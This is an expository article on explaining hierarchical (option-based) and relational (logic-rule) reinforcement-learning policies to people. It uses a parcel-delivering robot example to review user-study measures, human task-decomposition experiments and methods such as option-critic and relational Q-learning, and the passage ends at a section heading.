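# Explaining hierarchical and relational reinforcement-learning policies to human users

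## What are flat, hierarchical and relational policies, and what counts as explaining one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In many of the best-known agents, such as the game-playing programs AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, the policy is a large neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why the agent made a particular move. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such behaviour understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in the field.

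Much of this work starts from the idea that some policies are easier to explain because of how they are built. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) names decision trees, hierarchical agents and logic rules as typical designs whose inner logic is visible. This claim doesn't cover how people understand or respond to these policies. Someone may be able to read a policy, like the explanations that come with it, or understand the agent well enough to predict what it will do next, and each can happen without the others.

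### A robot, a key and a parcel

For example, suppose a robot is in a room of 10 by 10 cells, with a wall between two columns of cells and a single door in the wall. The robot starts on the same side as a key and a parcel. It has to fetch the key, open the door and deliver the parcel to a fixed spot on the other side. The key always starts in the same cell, and the door stays open once it has been opened.

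The state is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next. Here it consists of four facts: which of 100 cells the robot is in, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open, and where the parcel is. The parcel can be in any of the 100 cells or on the robot, so it has 101 possible positions, and there are 100 × 2 × 2 × 101 = 40,400 states in total. Some of these never occur (the robot cannot be beyond a door that is still shut), but the total indicates roughly how many situations a policy has to cover. It is far smaller than in problems where the input is a camera image. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates the state of the world from the agent's observation of it, because many agents see only part of their surroundings. This robot sees all four facts, so its observation is the same as the state.

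An action is what the agent can do in one time step. The robot has seven actions: a step in each of four directions, pick up, put down, and open. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action, for example 1 when the parcel reaches its spot and 0 otherwise.

Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives, for every state s, a probability π(s, a) of taking each action a. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value

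V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

which is the expected sum of rewards from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a delivery on the 40th step is worth 0.99³⁹, about 0.68, and a delivery on the 60th step about 0.55, so training favours short routes. Nothing in the reward refers to the key or the door. The robot will learn to fetch the key because no delivery happens otherwise, but the finished policy need not contain anything that corresponds to "getting the key", and this is where the trouble with explaining it begins.

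### Three kinds of policy

The simplest way to store the robot's policy is a table with 40,400 rows and an action in each. A flat neural policy replaces the table with one network. The network takes in the four facts (or a picture of the room) and outputs a probability for each of the seven primitive actions, and the robot takes one of them. The network contains thousands or millions of numerical weights. Qing and colleagues call it intractable to track and explain each parameter and then scale that up to the whole network.

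"Flat" and "neural" are separate properties. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) uses "flat" for an agent that has no actions lasting longer than one step. A small decision tree over the robot's seven actions is flat and quite readable, and a hierarchy can consist entirely of neural networks. Researchers who compare a hierarchy of named steps with a flat neural policy therefore change both properties at once.

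A hierarchical policy has two or more levels. At the lower level are reusable sub-behaviours, and the usual formal version of these is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start;
- π, the option's own policy, gives the probability π(s, a) of action a in state s while the option runs;
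- β, the termination condition, gives the probability β(s) that the option stops on reaching state s.

Their example is an option for opening a door. It can start only where there is a door, its policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the agent recognises that the door is open. While an option is running, the agent draws an action from π, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the option stops with probability β(s′). These steps repeat until the option stops, and the agent then chooses another option.

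For the robot, the initiation set of an option *fetch-key* could be the 100 × 2 × 101 = 20,200 states in which the robot does not hold the key. Its policy walks to the key's cell and picks the key up. Its β is 1 in every state where the robot holds the key and 0 elsewhere. The policy needs to cover only the states in the initiation set, and if its designer lets it ignore the door and the parcel, only the robot's cell matters and 100 cases remain. The definition of an option permits this second, much larger saving but does not provide it. Sutton and colleagues present their framework as neutral about which facts an agent may leave out. The basic definition also does not let the robot abandon the key after 50 unsuccessful steps. That requires what they call a semi-Markov option, whose choices and stopping may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

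The upper level is a policy over options. It is common to call it the manager and the level below it the worker. The robot's manager fits in four lines:

1. Without the key, run *fetch-key*.
2. With the key and the door shut, run *open-door*.
3. With the door open and the parcel not aboard, run *fetch-parcel*.
4. With the parcel aboard, run *deliver*.

Each option here ends at a subgoal, an intermediate condition on the way to delivery. Primitive actions count as options that last exactly one step, so a manager can choose from both primitive actions and longer options.

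Suppose a different manager sometimes sends the robot for the parcel first. Then the robot, in the same cell with the same four facts true, steps west on one occasion and east on another, depending on the option in force, so a full answer to "why west?" has to mention the option. Sutton and colleagues note that, in general, the primitive actions produced by a policy over options usually depend on more than the current state.

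The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that an option is more than a label, since it specifies where a behaviour can begin, how it proceeds and when it ends. An option does not need a name, or a purpose that a person would recognise. Many methods do attach an objective to each option, but Klissarov and colleagues allow all three components to be neural networks, and they warn that not every hierarchical algorithm produces interpretable behaviour. Formally, "Option 3" is as valid an option as *fetch-key*. The hope that options help with explanation depends on the cases where a phrase like "fetching the key" accurately describes a few dozen steps.

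A relational policy describes the world through objects and the relations between them. Its building blocks are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects: shut(door1), holding(key1), next_to(robot, door1). The policy consists of rules in first-order logic, the kind of logic that has variables standing for any object. One rule for the robot might be

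open(D) ← shut(D), holding(K), fits(K, D), next_to(robot, D).

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". For any door D and key K, the robot opens D if D is shut, the robot holds K, K fits D, and the robot is next to D. Two cells touch the door, and the parcel can be anywhere, so this rule determines the action in 2 × 101 = 202 of the 40,400 states. A whole policy also needs rules for moving and carrying, and a way to choose between rules when more than one applies.

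The variables matter more than the logical notation. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) contrasts rules with variables with ground rules, which apply to specific objects in a specific task. Its example is LEFT ← more-x(player, ball), which means that if the player is to the right of the ball, move left. If somebody adds door2, the rule with D and K still applies, but a ground rule about door1 doesn't cover the new door. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same claim for learned rules about stacking blocks, which still apply when the goal names different blocks or when the number of blocks rises to 10. Many researchers expect rules to be easier to explain partly because they carry over to new objects in this way. However, somebody has to supply predicates like "fits" and "next to", and something has to work out from the robot's sensors whether they are true.

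The two kinds of structure can also meet in one policy. *Fetch-key* could start where holding(key1) is false and stop where it is true.

### Reading a policy and getting an explanation of it

"Interpretable" and "explainable" have no settled meanings in this literature. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) found that many papers use them interchangeably, while others draw conflicting distinctions. One usage keeps "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for models that need a separate procedure to account for them. A slightly different distinction is more useful for studies with people. A policy is interpretable if a person can read its workings directly. An explanation is an account that a person receives of why the agent acted or how it acts in general.

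A policy can be readable without answering a user's question. Two thousand correct rules may each be readable, but a user who asks why the robot turned west wants a sentence. A user can also receive a fluent sentence about a network that nobody can read.

Whether an account explains anything also depends on who receives it. Krajna and colleagues draw on Halpern's definition, in which an explanation is relative to what its receiver already knows. Suppose the robot walks away from the door. If an onlooker knows the door needs a key but not where the key is, "the key is over there" explains the detour. If the onlooker can see the key but thinks the door is unlocked, they need to hear "the door is locked" instead. Readability can be studied without human users. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) trained simpler policies to imitate neural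 networks, translated them all into a common language, and scored them with two numerical proxies for how easily a human could follow the policy from state to action. Such scores are easy to compute and repeat, but they describe the text of the policy and don't measure what a user understands from it.

Explanations themselves differ in scope and in origin. A local explanation accounts for one action, and a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. A built-in (or intrinsic) explanation comes from the policy's own structure, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training. For the robot the combinations look like this:

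| | Built-in | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local: why did the robot just step west? | The option in force is *fetch-key*, and the key lies to the west | A heatmap on the input picture that highlights the pixels around the key |
| Global: how does the robot behave? | The manager's four lines, or the complete list of rules | A small decision tree that imitates the network, or a selection of typical video clips |

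*BXRL* (2026) proposes "behaviour", a recurring pattern in what the agent tends to do, as a missing level between a single action and a whole policy. It adds that nobody yet knows whether explanations at this level improve human understanding. Saulières likewise treats explanations of a particular sequence of interactions as a separate category. An option in progress is a natural candidate for this middle level, since it lasts longer than an action and ends well before the task does.

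The main worry about post-hoc explanations is whether they are faithful, meaning that they match what actually determined the action. A heatmap may highlight the key when the network is responding to a nearby corner of the wall. Built-in explanations are less exposed to this problem because the rule shown to the user is the one that chose the action. This advantage is smaller for options. The record that option 3 was running is faithful, but a researcher may have named it "fetch-key" after watching it, and that name could be wrong in the same way as the heatmap.

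Surveys tend to classify policies by form. Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable when its form makes it interpretable, and lists 54 such works, including 20 with hierarchical policies and 12 with rules. He notes that hierarchical reinforcement learning began as a way to improve performance and generalisation, and that only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works are concerned with interpretability. Being listed is therefore weak evidence that users have understood a policy.

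### What studies with people measure

Ratings are the most common measure. Participants say how much they agree with statements about the explanations. In *CausalXRL* (2026), the statements were that the explanations helped participants understand what the agents were doing, satisfied them, and contained enough information. Ratings can show how people feel about an explanation, including how well they believe they understand. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, caution that ratings can shift with the wording of a question and with who answers it.

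Researchers measure preferences by showing people two or more explanations of the same behaviour and asking which they prefer. This can show which one people favour, but all of the explanations may be poor.

Prediction tests a person's mental model, the working idea they have formed of how the agent behaves. It can show whether that idea matches what the agent really does. Gyevnar and Towers sort the possible questions by how far ahead they look:

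- Next action. This is easy to check, but people may guess well without help, and a single step reveals little about a task of several hundred steps.
- Overall goal. Researchers train several agents on different rewards and ask which goal a given agent has. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) used this design with 100 participants.
- Next subgoal. This suits long tasks, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's "true" subgoal, so researchers may have to label states by hand.
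- Counterfactuals. Participants say what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently.

The difficulty with subgoals should be milder for a hierarchical policy if each option's name fits its behaviour, because the program can record which option the manager chose. In all these tests, the explanation must not contain the answer. For example, a robot can help its user by saying "I am going to get the key", but showing the user that sentence before asking for the robot's subgoal would make the test useless.

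What a prediction test measures also depends on what participants can see while they predict. *ReShap* (2026) includes a comprehension task in which people receive states from Atari video games together with the interpretable policy and work out by hand which action follows. Success shows that they can read the policy, but only a test without the policy at hand can show whether they could anticipate the agent from memory.

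The joint task score measures what a person and an agent achieve together. It can show whether explanations make the pair more effective, although a team may also do well without using the explanations. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studied this setting with 38 participants: 14 in a control group, 14 with text support and 10 with audio. The researchers expected groups of this size to reveal only large effects. They recruited participants from a local academic community, and most were experienced video game players, who may need explanations less than others do.

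The most demanding measure is how well people perform afterwards. Participants learn from the agent, then take a test or do the task themselves, which can show whether the explanations gave them usable knowledge. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the agent acted as a Social Security expert and explained new concepts to people inexperienced in the subject. Their satisfaction was a poor substitute for their test results.

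Some researchers also record how long people take to answer. Gyevnar and Towers regard this time as a rough sign of mental effort that is easy to collect but very noisy.

All of these numbers need a baseline for comparison, and Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group without explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) shows why such a group is useful. Its participants had to identify the cause of an agent's problem. Across all scenarios, 64.86% of answers were correct with explanations, but even without them 26.52% were correct.

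## Why are options thought easier to explain, and how are they turned into explanations?

Suppose one delivery takes the parcel robot 36 moves: 10 to reach and pick up the key, 8 to reach and open the door, 7 to go back for the parcel and lift it, and 11 to carry it through the door and put it down. A log of primitive actions has 36 entries, most of them "west" or "north", while the manager's log has only four: *fetch-key*, *open-door*, *fetch-parcel* and *deliver*.

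The argument for options is based on this difference. A hierarchy leaves fewer decisions to explain, and each can have a name that people already understand. That name gives the reason for every move inside the option. If a user asks why the robot stepped west, the answer is that it was fetching the key. There might be no such answer for a flat neural policy that made the same 36 moves.

Even when an option lasts for many steps and has an accurate name, its subgoal only partly explains a move, because the user can still ask why the robot is fetching the key. The user can find the answer in the first line of the parcel robot's four-line manager, which sends the robot for the key whenever it has none. In many systems, however, the manager is a neural network, so the user can learn which subgoal a move serves but can't read why the manager chose it.

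### What a hierarchy saves

"Fetching the key" is a short description only for someone who knows what it involves. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, worked out when a hierarchy is worth this extra knowledge. They start from a set of tasks and the behaviour that solves them, and score each possible hierarchy by

P(behaviour | hierarchy) = Σ P(behaviour | π) P(π | hierarchy),

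where the sum runs over every policy π that an agent with those options could have. If all these policies are deterministic and equally likely, the score is simply the fraction of them that produce the right behaviour. The hierarchy with the highest score needs the fewest attempts, on (geometric) average, to find a solution by trial and error. Solway and colleagues prove that it also needs the fewest bits to write the behaviour down.

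In a simplified calculation for the robot, options save bits when they are reused across deliveries. With seven primitive actions, each move takes log₂7 ≈ 2.81 bits to describe, so a delivery of 36 moves takes about 101 bits. If *fetch-key* and *open-door* are added as options, describing their 18 moves once takes 51 bits. The robot then has nine choices at the top level, each taking log₂9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and a delivery consists of two options and 18 single moves, which takes 63 bits. The total for one delivery is 114 bits, more than without the options. Over ten deliveries of the same length, with the parcel in ten different places, the flat description takes 1,011 bits and the hierarchical one 685, because the trips to the key and the door are each described only once.

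So the benefit comes from reuse, and the same is probably true of explanations. An option's name is likely to save effort if the user has seen the behaviour before or can guess it from the name, but otherwise the user has to learn what the name means.

### Do people divide tasks in the same places?

People easily come up with names like *fetch-key* if they divide up the task roughly as the agent does. Psychologists have studied how people divide up tasks, mostly tasks that participants carry out themselves.

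Solway and colleagues had 40 participants learn the layout of a small town with ten locations, without seeing a map. Participants practised picking out each location's three neighbours for 40 to 55 minutes. Then, before making any deliveries, they chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere in town. Two locations linked the halves of the town, but every location had three neighbours and came up about equally often during practice, so nothing obvious marked these two out. Participants still made them their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations, after adjustment for chance.

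Three smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Ten participants were asked to list the locations on a shortest route in any order, and they tended to start with the bottleneck. Another 21 judged whether a given location lay on the route, and were quicker when it lay on the border between two regions. The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some of its problems have two equally short solutions, one of which crosses fewer borders between regions of the puzzle. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose the solution with fewer crossings and 7 mostly chose the other.

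Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested 806 people on 30 randomly sampled graphs. They propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. Doorways and similar bottlenecks are often such subgoals, and many option-discovery algorithms select them too.

The options framework fits other experiments less well. *Temporal and state abstractions for efficient learning, transfer and composition in humans* (Xia and Collins, 2021) used it to explain how people carry multi-step skills over to new tasks. *An algorithmic account for how humans efficiently learn, transfer, and compose hierarchically* (Li and Collins, 2025) extended the earlier study's task and tested 1,026 students. In each trial, students had to open a gold or silver chest with one of four keys,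 then open a red or blue chest inside it with one of four other keys. The right key for the inner chest depended on the colours of both chests. Students found the right keys by trial and error over 12 blocks, and the rules changed between blocks without warning.

The first six blocks alternated between two sets of rules. Blocks 7 and 11 tested what the students had stored by introducing new rules that kept some of what they had learned and changed the rest. An option stores a course of action over time. If the students had done the same, they should have found new rules easier when some familiar sequences of an outer key and then an inner key still worked. They did no better with such rules than with rules that kept no sequences (p = 0.78).

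Keeping the familiar pair of candidate keys for each inner colour, whatever the outer chest had been, seemed to help. Students made fewer errors with these rules than with the rules that kept some sequences (p = 0.037). The evidence is weak because the difference appeared in only one of two samples when Li and Collins analysed them separately. These results come from the 591 best performers. Li and Collins dropped 181 students who did no better than chance, and report that the 254 in between showed broadly the same pattern.

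Li and Collins also fitted computer models to the students' choices. In a "forward" model, seeing the gold outer chest prompts a plan for whichever inner chest comes next. In a "backward" model, seeing the red inner chest prompts a plan that depends on the remembered colour of the outer chest. Where the two models predicted different choices, the backward model fitted better. An option is a forward structure, because the manager picks it first and its policy then determines the response to what follows. Li and Collins therefore describe their result as a departure from the standard framework.

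How much this matters for a robot is uncertain. The inner chest's colour was random, so students could not plan for it. Li and Collins ask whether planning would strengthen forward structures. The parcel robot always needs the key before the door, which gives people a reason to think ahead. The students also all came from one university.

The experiments by Solway and colleagues and by Li and Collins therefore partly support the premise. People do split up tasks, and in route-finding they split them at places that suit options. But neither group asked participants to follow or predict another agent's behavior. Someone who plans a route through a doorway may well find "heading for the doorway" a natural description of what a robot is doing, but showing that would require a different experiment.

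### Options with names made of words

The most direct way to name options is to have the manager issue its commands in words. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) did this in Minecraft in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moves coloured blocks in a room. Each task is a two-word instruction that combines one of four skills (find, get, put or stack) with one of six colours, giving 24 tasks.

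The agent learns the skills in stages, from finding to stacking. After the first stage its policy has four parts:

- the base policy, which is the whole policy from the stage before and can carry out the older instructions;
- the instruction policy, which picks an instruction for the base policy;
- the augmented flat policy, which picks a primitive action directly;
- the switch policy, which decides at each step whether to issue an instruction or take a primitive action.

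The upper level chooses again only after the current instruction has finished. The agent also tracks which choices followed which in successful episodes and uses these statistics to favour sensible orders, such as getting a block before putting it down.

The result is a plan that a person can break down into smaller steps. In one example, "Stack blue" breaks down into "Get blue", "Find blue" and "Put blue", and "Get blue" breaks down into "Find blue" and a turn to the left. The upper level can use an older skill only by issuing its instruction, so the log accurately records what the upper level commanded.

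However, the verbal descriptions do not explain the agent's lowest-level behaviour. The augmented flat policy chose the turn to the left, and the log records no reason for it. "Find blue" is a flat neural policy, so nobody can read from it how the agent finds anything. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) still classes the system as inherently interpretable, which is a judgement about its design. Shu and colleagues support their claim with printed examples of plans and report no test with users.

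The hierarchy did not reduce this agent's performance. Shu and colleagues trained it to get a block when there was only one in the room, then tested it with several blocks present. It got the right one in 94% of trials, compared with 29% for a flat policy given the same instructions. On the full set of tasks, including stacking, the flat policy still did not perform well after four days of training. However, people had to decide which skills the hierarchical agent should learn at each stage, and each task needed its own reward. The agent's explanations are also limited to four verbs and six colours.

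### Subgoals as points in space

A robot arm may have no obvious list of skills to name. *Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) instead uses positions as subgoals. In its simulations, an arm has to push a cube to a target on a table or lift it to a target in the air. The manager outputs a position for the cube, shown on screen as a green dot, and the worker moves the arm to bring the cube there. The last subgoal is always the target itself.

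At the start of training, each earlier subgoal is the cube's current position plus random noise. These points are close enough for the worker to learn to reach, and a learned manager gradually takes over choosing the earlier subgoals. Both levels also learn from failures through hindsight experience replay. If the cube ends up in the wrong place, the program treats some of that experience as if that place had been the goal, so the failed attempt becomes an example of how to reach it.

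The dot shows a bystander where the cube is due to go next. To show why the manager chose that point, Beyret and colleagues drew a heatmap of Q(o, sg, g), the expected reward from choosing point sg on the table as the subgoal in situation o with final goal g. The manager chooses the point with the highest value. After one round of training, the values were almost the same everywhere. By the end of training, they were highest about halfway between the cube and the target.

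The hierarchical agent learned slightly more slowly at pushing and slightly faster at lifting than a non-hierarchical agent that also used hindsight replay. But its subgoals explain less than a name would, because a point halfway across the table makes the worker's job easier and has no further purpose that a person would recognise. The heatmap is easy to read mainly because a table is flat. Beyret and colleagues also trained a simulated hand to turn a cube, where each subgoal is an orientation, and found it harder to see that the subgoals lay on the way to the goal. They judged how clear the subgoals were by looking at the pictures themselves, without participants.

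### A subgoal as context for expected reward

A subgoal can also make another explanation less ambiguous. Reward decomposition splits the value of an action into parts. The designer writes the reward as a sum of components, the agent learns a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each component c, and the total value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, a program can show the difference Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) for each component c, usually as a bar chart.

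Suppose the parcel robot also loses reward when it passes close to a hot stove to its west. The robot steps east, and the chart shows a long bar for progress and almost nothing for the stove. The robot may be going to continue east, where the stove is irrelevant, or it may be about to turn back and has never learned to avoid the stove. A user can't tell which from the chart, because it covers only a single step.

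In a hierarchical agent, the worker's values also depend on the current subgoal g, so they become Q_c(s, a; g), and the user can see g beside the chart. The short stove bar is expected if the subgoal lies to the east, but if it lies to the west, just behind the stove, the same bar is a reason to look more closely and perhaps to stop the robot. The subgoal and the chart also explain different things, since "fetching the key" does not explain why the robot took a detour on the way.

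The chart can still be ambiguous because its bars show the future reward predicted under the robot's own policy. A short stove bar can mean that the robot knows nothing about the stove, or that it avoids the stove so reliably that it expects no loss. The values can also keep changing long after the robot has become successful, so the chart partly depends on when training stopped. The designer also has to divide both the task and the reward by hand. The argument for combining the two rests on researchers' own reading of such charts in simple navigation tasks, and only a study with users could show that the combination helps them.

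### Subgoals without names

In all these systems, a person chose what a subgoal could be, such as a phrase, a position or an option on a list. Shu and colleagues note that earlier hierarchical systems usually represented a task by a latent variable, a set of numbers that gets its meaning only as the levels train together. The numbers 0.31, −1.20 and 0.04 may work well as a command for the worker but mean nothing to a user. With such commands, the log still has four entries instead of 36, but none of them is an explanation.

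Some methods of discovering options make them easier to name than others do. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* distinguishes methods that first look for special states or clusters of states from methods that learn the options' policies directly. Methods that start from states produce something a person can look at, such as a doorway. A directly learned policy may have no clear destination, in which case someone has to watch it and guess what it is for.

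In *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Rafati and Noelle (2018) look for subgoals among the states an agent has visited. Their agent moves through four rooms, earning 10 points for reaching a key and 100 for then reaching a car. Their program searches a small memory of the agent's recent experience for groups of similar states and for outliers, whereas the scheme they build on requires the designer to list promising subgoals in advance. Good subgoals in this task would be the doorways, the key and the car, all of which a person could easily name. Naming them is still a separate step, though, and it gets harder when a state is not a place on a map.

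Learned subgoals may often look familiar to people. *Learning to Decompose* found human-like preferences for subgoals in neural networks that learned to travel through graphs. The evidence about how people choose subgoals is also strongest for graphs of connected places, so it would be risky to assume that subgoals learned for a robot hand or a video game will look familiar too.

Researchers usually deal with nameless subgoals by specifying subgoals by hand. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, build the subgoals for a block-moving robot from predicates about space and touch, so that each subgoal has a meaning before training begins. They argue that this makes it easier for an expert to supervise the robot and step in, and removes the need for complicated reward functions. However, they assume the robot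 already has the predicates.

Hand-made subgoals can also slow an agent's learning. In simulations by Solway and colleagues, an agent given options for walking to the doorways of a set of rooms learned much faster than a flat agent, but one given options for walking into the corners learned much more slowly than the flat agent. "Going to the corner" is just as easy to understand as "going to the doorway", so a clear name doesn't show that an option is useful.

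Even sensible subgoals can rule out a better route. Suppose the parcel lies directly between the key and the door. The robot's manager sends it to open the door first and then back for the parcel, and the delivery takes 36 moves. A flat policy could learn to pick up the parcel on the way to the door and finish in 24. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, the flat policy's delivery is worth 0.79 and the manager's 0.70. A designer could add a line to the manager to recover the difference, but this would make the explanation longer.

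Large language models could take over some of this design work. The 2025 overview by Klissarov and colleagues lists them as a way to discover options, alongside the agent's own experience and stored data. For explanation, it matters when the model supplies the name. If it proposes "get the key" before training, someone still has to turn the phrase into a test that a program can check, but the worker then trains on that test, so the name describes what the option is for. If the model names a finished option from recordings of it, the name is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong, just like one from a researcher.

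### Options that last one step, or for ever

Learning the options together with the manager avoids most of the manual design. In the option-critic architecture, introduced by Pierre-Luc Bacon and Doina Precup, the program adjusts the options' policies, their stopping conditions and the manager at the same time to increase reward. But options earn no extra reward for being recognisable to a person.

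Take the stopping condition β of the current option ω, and let ϑ be the numbers that control it. When the robot reaches a state s′, option-critic changes ϑ in the direction

−(∂β(s′)/∂ϑ) · A(s′, ω), where A(s′, ω) = Q(s′, ω) − V(s′).

Here Q(s′, ω) is the expected reward from continuing with ω, and V(s′) is the expected reward from choosing an option afresh. If A is negative, the option becomes more likely to stop in that state. If the manager always picks the best option available, V(s′) is the largest of the options' values, so A is zero when ω is still the best choice and negative otherwise. With accurate values, the update can therefore make stopping more likely but never less likely.

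Options tend to shrink over many updates until they last about one step, because the agent isn't penalized for switching. Choosing again is never worse than continuing, since the agent can choose to continue the same option. The robot's log then has 36 entries again, each with an option number instead of a direction, which makes it less informative than the flat log.

The opposite can also happen. A single option's policy can cover every state and earn as much reward as any hierarchy. If one option happens to improve early, the manager chooses it more often, so it gets more practice and improves further while the others stay poor. The log then has a single entry, "option 1", for the whole delivery. In both cases the robot may deliver every parcel on time, so its reward will not show that the hierarchy has become useless as an explanation.

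A common remedy is to penalize the agent by a small amount η whenever it stops one option and chooses another. The update then uses A(s′, ω) + η instead of A(s′, ω). Suppose that continuing the current option is worth 0.69 and the best alternative is worth 0.70. Without the penalty, A is −0.01 and the option becomes more likely to stop. With η = 0.02, the sum is +0.01 and the option becomes more likely to continue.

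The drawback is that the robot now sticks with a slightly worse option. Somebody also has to choose η. If it is too small, the options still shrink, and if it is too large, one option runs for the whole task. More importantly, η affects only how long an option lasts. An option that reliably runs for nine steps could cover the last five steps to the key and the first four towards the door, and no short name would describe it well.

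Fixed subtasks prevent this kind of collapse more directly, because *fetch-key* ends exactly when the robot has the key. Shu and colleagues get a similar effect by letting each instruction run to its end. Both approaches require the design work that learned options were supposed to avoid.

The manager may also need explaining. Some researchers make it a decision tree that chooses among a few learned skills. A user can then follow why the agent chose a skill, but not how the skill works, and the designer has to fit the agent's behaviour into those few skills.

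### When the worker does something else

An option with a sensible length and a clear name can still mislead users, because the name describes what the manager commanded, which may differ from what they see the worker do. Researchers can measure how well the two match, for example by counting how often an option called *fetch-key* ends with the robot holding the key.

The success rates reported by Shu and colleagues come close to such a measure. In the small rooms where the agent trained, it ended up in front of the right block in 99.5% of "find" tasks and picked up the right block in 97% of "get" tasks. When the researchers removed a wall to make one big room, the rates fell to 72.3% and 64.8%. The log used the same words, but in the new room "Get blue" described what happened only about two times in three. A flat policy with the same instructions did worse, at 51.5% and 45%, so the hierarchy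 made the labels more reliable, but not reliable enough to trust in a new setting.

Shu and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to the upper level's ability to repeat an instruction when the base policy fails to finish it. One of their printed plans has "Find" twice in a row for this reason. A user reading that plan might reasonably conclude that the agent was looking for two blocks.

One episode in *Dot-to-Dot* shows the mismatch. The simulated hand had to turn a cube to a first orientation and then to the final one. It ran out of time before reaching the first, but the manager moved on to the next subgoal and the hand still finished the task. Beyret and colleagues point out that the missed subgoal was useful anyway, because it brought the cube closer to its final orientation. That is a fair point about performance, but a person relying on the display to predict where the cube would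 go next would have been wrong.

Training can encourage such mismatches. A manager that learns only from the final reward will choose whatever subgoal leads to good results, whether or not the worker reaches it. If the worker always stops a little short, the manager can learn to set subgoals slightly beyond where it needs the worker to go. To keep labels accurate, the designer can reward the worker for reaching its subgoal, recheck the success rate whenever the environment changes, and show the user when an option ended without reaching its subgoal. Rewarding the worker requires a second reward function, and the other two measures require an automated test for each subgoal, which is easy to write for "holding the key" but much harder for a set of latent numbers.

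The aims of performance and explanation can conflict. As a next step for their system, Beyret and colleagues suggest subgoals that the robot need not reach but that guide it in a useful direction. These might well help the robot learn, but the green dot would then mark a place where the cube was never going to be.

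## Why are logical rules thought easier to explain, and how are they learned?

Suppose somebody leaves a second parcel in the robot's room. It too can be in any of the 100 cells or on the robot, so the number of states rises from 40,400 to 40,400 × 101 = 4,080,400. A table of actions would need 101 times as many rows. A flat neural policy has no rows, but it would need a new input for the second parcel, and then more training. The following rule needs neither:

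pick_up(X) ← undelivered(X), open(D), same_cell(robot, X).

For any parcel X and door D, the robot picks up X if X has not reached its spot, D is open, and the robot is in the same cell as X. The rule is the same for one parcel or twenty. The earlier rule for opening the door also stays the same when a second parcel is added, but the number of states in which it determines the action rises from 202 to 202 × 101 = 20,402.

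Rules also help with explanation by leaving out irrelevant facts. The door rule doesn't mention parcels, so a reader can tell that moving a parcel makes no difference to when the robot opens the door, as long as no other rule interferes. When the robot opens the door, the reason is the set of facts that satisfied the rule: door1 was shut, the robot held key1, key1 fits door1, and the robot was next to door1. A flat neural policy provides no such list, because any input may affect any output. A rule can also give the reason for a single choice, whereas an option's name gives the purpose of a few dozen moves.

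A rule can still leave part of the choice open. If two parcels are undelivered, a rule that sends the robot towards any undelivered parcel applies to both, so "that parcel is undelivered" doesn't explain why the robot went to the one on the left. A designer could add a predicate such as nearest(X), but this makes the rule longer and gives the user one more term to learn.

### Logical trees for the blocks world

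Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001) began this line of work with *Relational Reinforcement Learning*. They used the blocks world, in which an agent moves a few blocks on a table, one at a time. The agent's state is a set of facts such as on(a, b), which means block a is on block b. Its goal might be to build a single column or to put one particular block on another. This was the first use of first-order logic in reinforcement learning, according to Jiang and Luo's *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and the agent did not need to know beforehand how its actions would change the world.

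The agent learned the value Q(s, a) of each action and stored its estimates in a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree tests a logical condition, such as whether any block is on top of X, and each leaf holds a value. Because the conditions contain variables, the same tree works for different blocks.

But values don't carry over well to larger problems. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 0.9, the right move is worth 1 when it completes the task, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier. Taller columns take more steps to dismantle, so they produce values for which the tree has no leaf, even though the right move is still to take the top block off. Džeroski and colleagues therefore used the learned values to train another tree, which sorts actions into optimal and non-optimal ones. This policy tree is also closer to an explanation, because a rule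 such as "optimal if X is in the way" is easier to use than a value such as 0.81.

Jiang and Luo object that these methods scale poorly to complex tasks and often need the designer to supply helpful predicates, such as one that counts blocks. The methods also can't use the gradient-based training that made deep learning successful.

### Weighing every possible rule

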